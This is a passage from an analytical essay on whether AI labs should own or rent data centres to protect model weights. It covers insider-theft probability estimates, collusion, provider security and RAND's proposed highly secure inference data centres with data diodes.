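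On a leased site, whether a lab can destroy its old storage hardware depends on who owns the machines. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20. If each generation of machines lasts five years, a 20-year agreement will cover four rounds of installation and removal. A lab can't shred equipment that it has to return, so it would want the right to keep every component that stores data. Paying for the missing parts would cost very little compared with a lease of this size.

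A lab that leases its hardware may also depend on a rival's financial backing. Dina reports that Google guarantees a $35 billion loan that Anthropic uses to lease chips at five data centres. The guarantee doesn't give Google's staff physical access to the chips, but the lab's lawyers should still check who may take possession of them if the payments stop.

### Risks that stay or grow

A lab that owns its hardware still has to trust the manufacturers. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with computers, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels such as radio emissions and power use. An owner can at least keep strangers farther from the building. But a large cloud provider may find it easier to demand an inspection, because it buys more from the same factories and has done so for longer.

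Buying hardware does even less to protect research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of it away. Linwei Ding, for example, copied the designs of data centres that Google owned.

Owning hardware may make some risks worse. A large provider usually keeps its technicians and host engineers apart, and neither group knows much about how the lab's models work. A lab that runs its own site employs both groups as well as the researchers, and in a hurry it may give one trusted person all three kinds of access. It also loses the provider's independent record of who opened which server, which could be the best evidence if a lab executive tried to take the weights to a competitor.

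Moving to owned sites also takes years, during which the weights are in both places. Anthropic, for example, is adding dedicated sites while still renting from four suppliers. Because a thief needs only one copy, the new sites add to the risk, however secure they are, until the lab removes its best models from the rented machines.

Having as few sites as possible isn't always wise either. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government. According to the study, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, partly because many replacement parts come from China. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is even roughly right, a lab with two sites has much more to lose from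 sabotage than one with 20, although its weights are safer from theft.

### The case for large providers

Amazon and Google have spent years building security hardware, such as AWS's Nitro servers and Google's Titan chip, that a lab would have to buy or do without. They can spread the cost over millions of customers. They also see attacks on all those customers, which gives their security teams practice that a new data-centre operator can't get.

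RAND's security levels partly support this argument. An organisation that needs only SL1 or SL2 gets physical security as part of the rental, and would probably be less secure with its own server room. But a frontier lab needs much more than SL2, and from SL3 upwards a provider's large staff and many tenants start to become security disadvantages.

It is uncertain how well the labs would secure their own data centres. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The estimate was informal and is now 18 months old. Perrigo reports that a former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers about a weakness that staff had reported internally and that went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Former insiders blamed a culture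 that favoured speed, and a company racing for computing capacity is likely to open its first data centres quickly.

Experience doesn't guarantee security either. Microsoft is one of the most experienced providers in the world, and Storm-0558 still got into its customers' email. The Harris brothers also say they learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which thieves took intellectual property. They name neither the company nor what it lost, so their account is only weak evidence that companies can be robbed even when they don't rent.

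Labs lack a good security standard whether they own their hardware or rent it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, analyzes the gaps and makes some basic recommendations. Until there is a better standard, a large cloud provider can rely on its own unwritten practices, but a lab building its first site has fewer of them.

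### What the number of people tells us

The case for ownership is that the lab chooses, vets and watches everyone who can reach its models. A simple sum shows why this could matter a great deal. Suppose each person with access has a chance $p$ of attempting a theft in a given year, and that people decide independently. With $N$ people, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The midpoints of Oliver Habryka's two guesses about Anthropic put $N$ at 2,500 people if a provider's staff are included and 75 if only the lab's own insiders are. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, an invented figure, the chance of an attempt is about 2.5 percent a year in the first case and 0.075 percent in the second.

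But a lab that buys its hardware needs people to run the buildings, in addition to the 75 who already work with the models. Anthropic expected its $50 billion project with Fluidstack to create about 800 permanent jobs. Many of those people will never touch a server, so counting all of them overstates the risk. The project's 2,400 construction workers should be gone before the model weights arrive, but any device they hide in the walls will remain.

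| Who has access | People | Yearly chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's present insiders only | 75 | 0.075% |
| Those insiders and 800 site workers | 875 | 0.87% |
| Lab and provider staff on rented machines | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Rented machines and the new sites together | 3,300 | 3.2% |

On these assumptions, owning all of its hardware cuts a lab's risk of theft by about two thirds, not 97 percent. The risk is highest during the years when the lab has both owned and rented sites.

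**Vetting** changes $p$, each person's chance of attempting a theft. If the lab's screening halves $p$, the figure for the owned site's 875 people falls to about 0.44 percent. If the lab hires in a rush and the average person is four times as likely to try, the figure rises to about 3.4 percent, which is worse than renting. The two options break even when $p$ at the owned site is a little under three times as high, because the rented machines have 2,500 people around them and the owned site has 875. No published data show whether a real lab would be above or below that point.

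**Controls** decide how many attempts succeed. Suppose an experienced provider stops 95 percent of attempts and a lab new to the business stops 80 percent:

$$2.5\% \times 0.05 \approx 0.12\% \qquad\qquad 0.87\% \times 0.20 \approx 0.17\%$$

The provider does better even though it has nearly three times as many people. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument for ownership, but a lab could fix it with time and money.

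**Collusion** matters when no single person has enough access. Say a provider has 2,000 technicians and 500 host engineers, and a theft takes one of each. If both kinds of thief turn up independently, the chance of having one of each in the same year is about

$$2\% \times 0.5\% = 0.01\%$$

and they would still have to find each other. Now take a lab that gives just 20 of its own people both kinds of access. Any one of them could act alone, and the chance that one tries is about 0.02 percent, twice as high. How a company divides up the work can therefore matter more than how many people it employs.

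The multiplication fails if somebody recruits both thieves, as a foreign intelligence service or a senior executive might. The main risk to the recruiter is then that someone who refuses will report the approach. If the recruiter has to approach 20 people to find two who agree, and each of the other 18 has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is $0.9^{18}$, or about 15 percent. A lab can cheaply lower that chance by making it easy to report an approach and rewarding people who do, but it can't easily get a provider's staff to report approaches.

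### Data centres built to keep secrets

Buying ordinary servers and guarding them may not be enough against a state. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harris brothers call for a new data-centre build with "security baked in from the ground up". Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can bring up to the necessary standard, and the brothers think even OpenAI's Stargate sites are probably vulnerable. IAPS also says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Anthropic is committing to buildings, in some cases for 20 years, before it chooses the chips, so any security features it leaves out of the buildings now could be missing for a long time. The same applies to OpenAI if 22V Research is right about its plans.

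The most developed proposal is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026). In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could meet SL5, but it now says that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 site for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. This is plausible because the site does far less than a normal data centre.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and controls what may pass between them. Some connections are data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever software an attacker installs. RAND calls for formal verification of the rules by which the parts exchange messages, which means a mathematical proof that the rules do what their designers specified. Each component has only the features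 it needs, because every extra feature is another thing to attack and to prove safe.

Prompts have to get in and answers have to get out, so diodes can't seal the site completely. They can make the way out very narrow, though. Suppose a secure site sends ten replies a second at 5 kilobytes each, and the hardware can't send any faster. Even a thief who took over the entire outgoing link would need

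$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{5 \times 10^{4} \text{ bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 231 \text{ days}$$

to send out a terabyte, and no genuine user would get an answer in all that time. A popular service, which has to send thousands of replies a second, can't have a link that narrow.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) show how engineers might arrive at such a design. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre performs, and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what anyone may bring in, very few people on site, and a service that works intermittently and tolerates delay. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". If they are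 right, a lab gains little protection against a strong state by owning a conventional site.

### What such a site can't do

These restrictions would hurt a normal business. A model without a live connection can't search the web, open a customer's files or work as an agent on other computers, which is much of what people now pay for. With fixed software, a lab can't release an improved model whenever it likes, and a flaw in the program that runs the model remains until somebody carries in a replacement. If 5 percent of the accelerators fail each year and nobody goes in to replace them, the site loses nearly a tenth of its capacity in two years.

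RAND accepts that such sites won't suit most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges interested parties to start detailed design and prototypes. Emergency response is a poor fit for the intermittent service that Comer and Young chose in March, so the two designs may differ on this point.

The site also protects a model only if no copies exist elsewhere. If a lab runs the same weights in 50 ordinary data centres, a thief will target one of those. RAND's design is for models that a lab has already trained, so the lab also needs an equally secure place for training, or at least a way to be sure it has destroyed every copy left over from training. The design therefore suits a model that a lab uses internally or supplies to a government better than one it sells to the public.

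Staffing may be a harder problem than hardware. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart wondered whether inference would be possible at SL5 at all. RAND's proposal is a partial answer, but other difficulties from the talk remain. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and the strict separation of information used in government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. A site with fixed software and hardly any staff avoids some of these problems, because few people need clearance and researchers don't have to be there. That arrangement doesn't work for training a new model, because researchers have to make constant adjustments.

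### Could a provider run one for a lab?

A cloud provider could probably build such a site better than a lab, because designing special-purpose hardware and proving that it works is closer to what Amazon and Google already do than to what labs do. Thiergart expects SL5 to require the labs, the largest cloud companies and the US government to work together.

The design also makes it less important who the operator is. In an ordinary data centre, the provider needs extensive access because it is always repairing and updating the servers. If the software never changes and almost nobody goes in, the provider can supply the building, power, cooling and guards without touching the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have a similar goal for confidential computing. The lab would hold the keys and approve the software, and opening a rack would take one person from the lab and one from the provider.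 A theft would then need accomplices at both, which is harder to arrange than a conspiracy inside a lab that owns its hardware.

The provider would still have unsupervised access to the building for years, and someone would have to be trusted to install the locks. A provider that wanted the weights could add a hidden component during construction, or open a rack and claim there was an emergency. The lab would need its own inspectors on site from the first delivery of equipment, tamper sensors that report to the lab and not to the provider, and a system that destroys the keys when a sensor goes off. A false alarm would take the model offline, perhaps for days, because the lab would have to inspect the machines before reloading the weights. This would be an odd service for a provider that competes on reliability to sell, and the lab would have to pay for a building full of expensive chips that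 sit idle whenever nobody can confirm that they haven't been tampered with.
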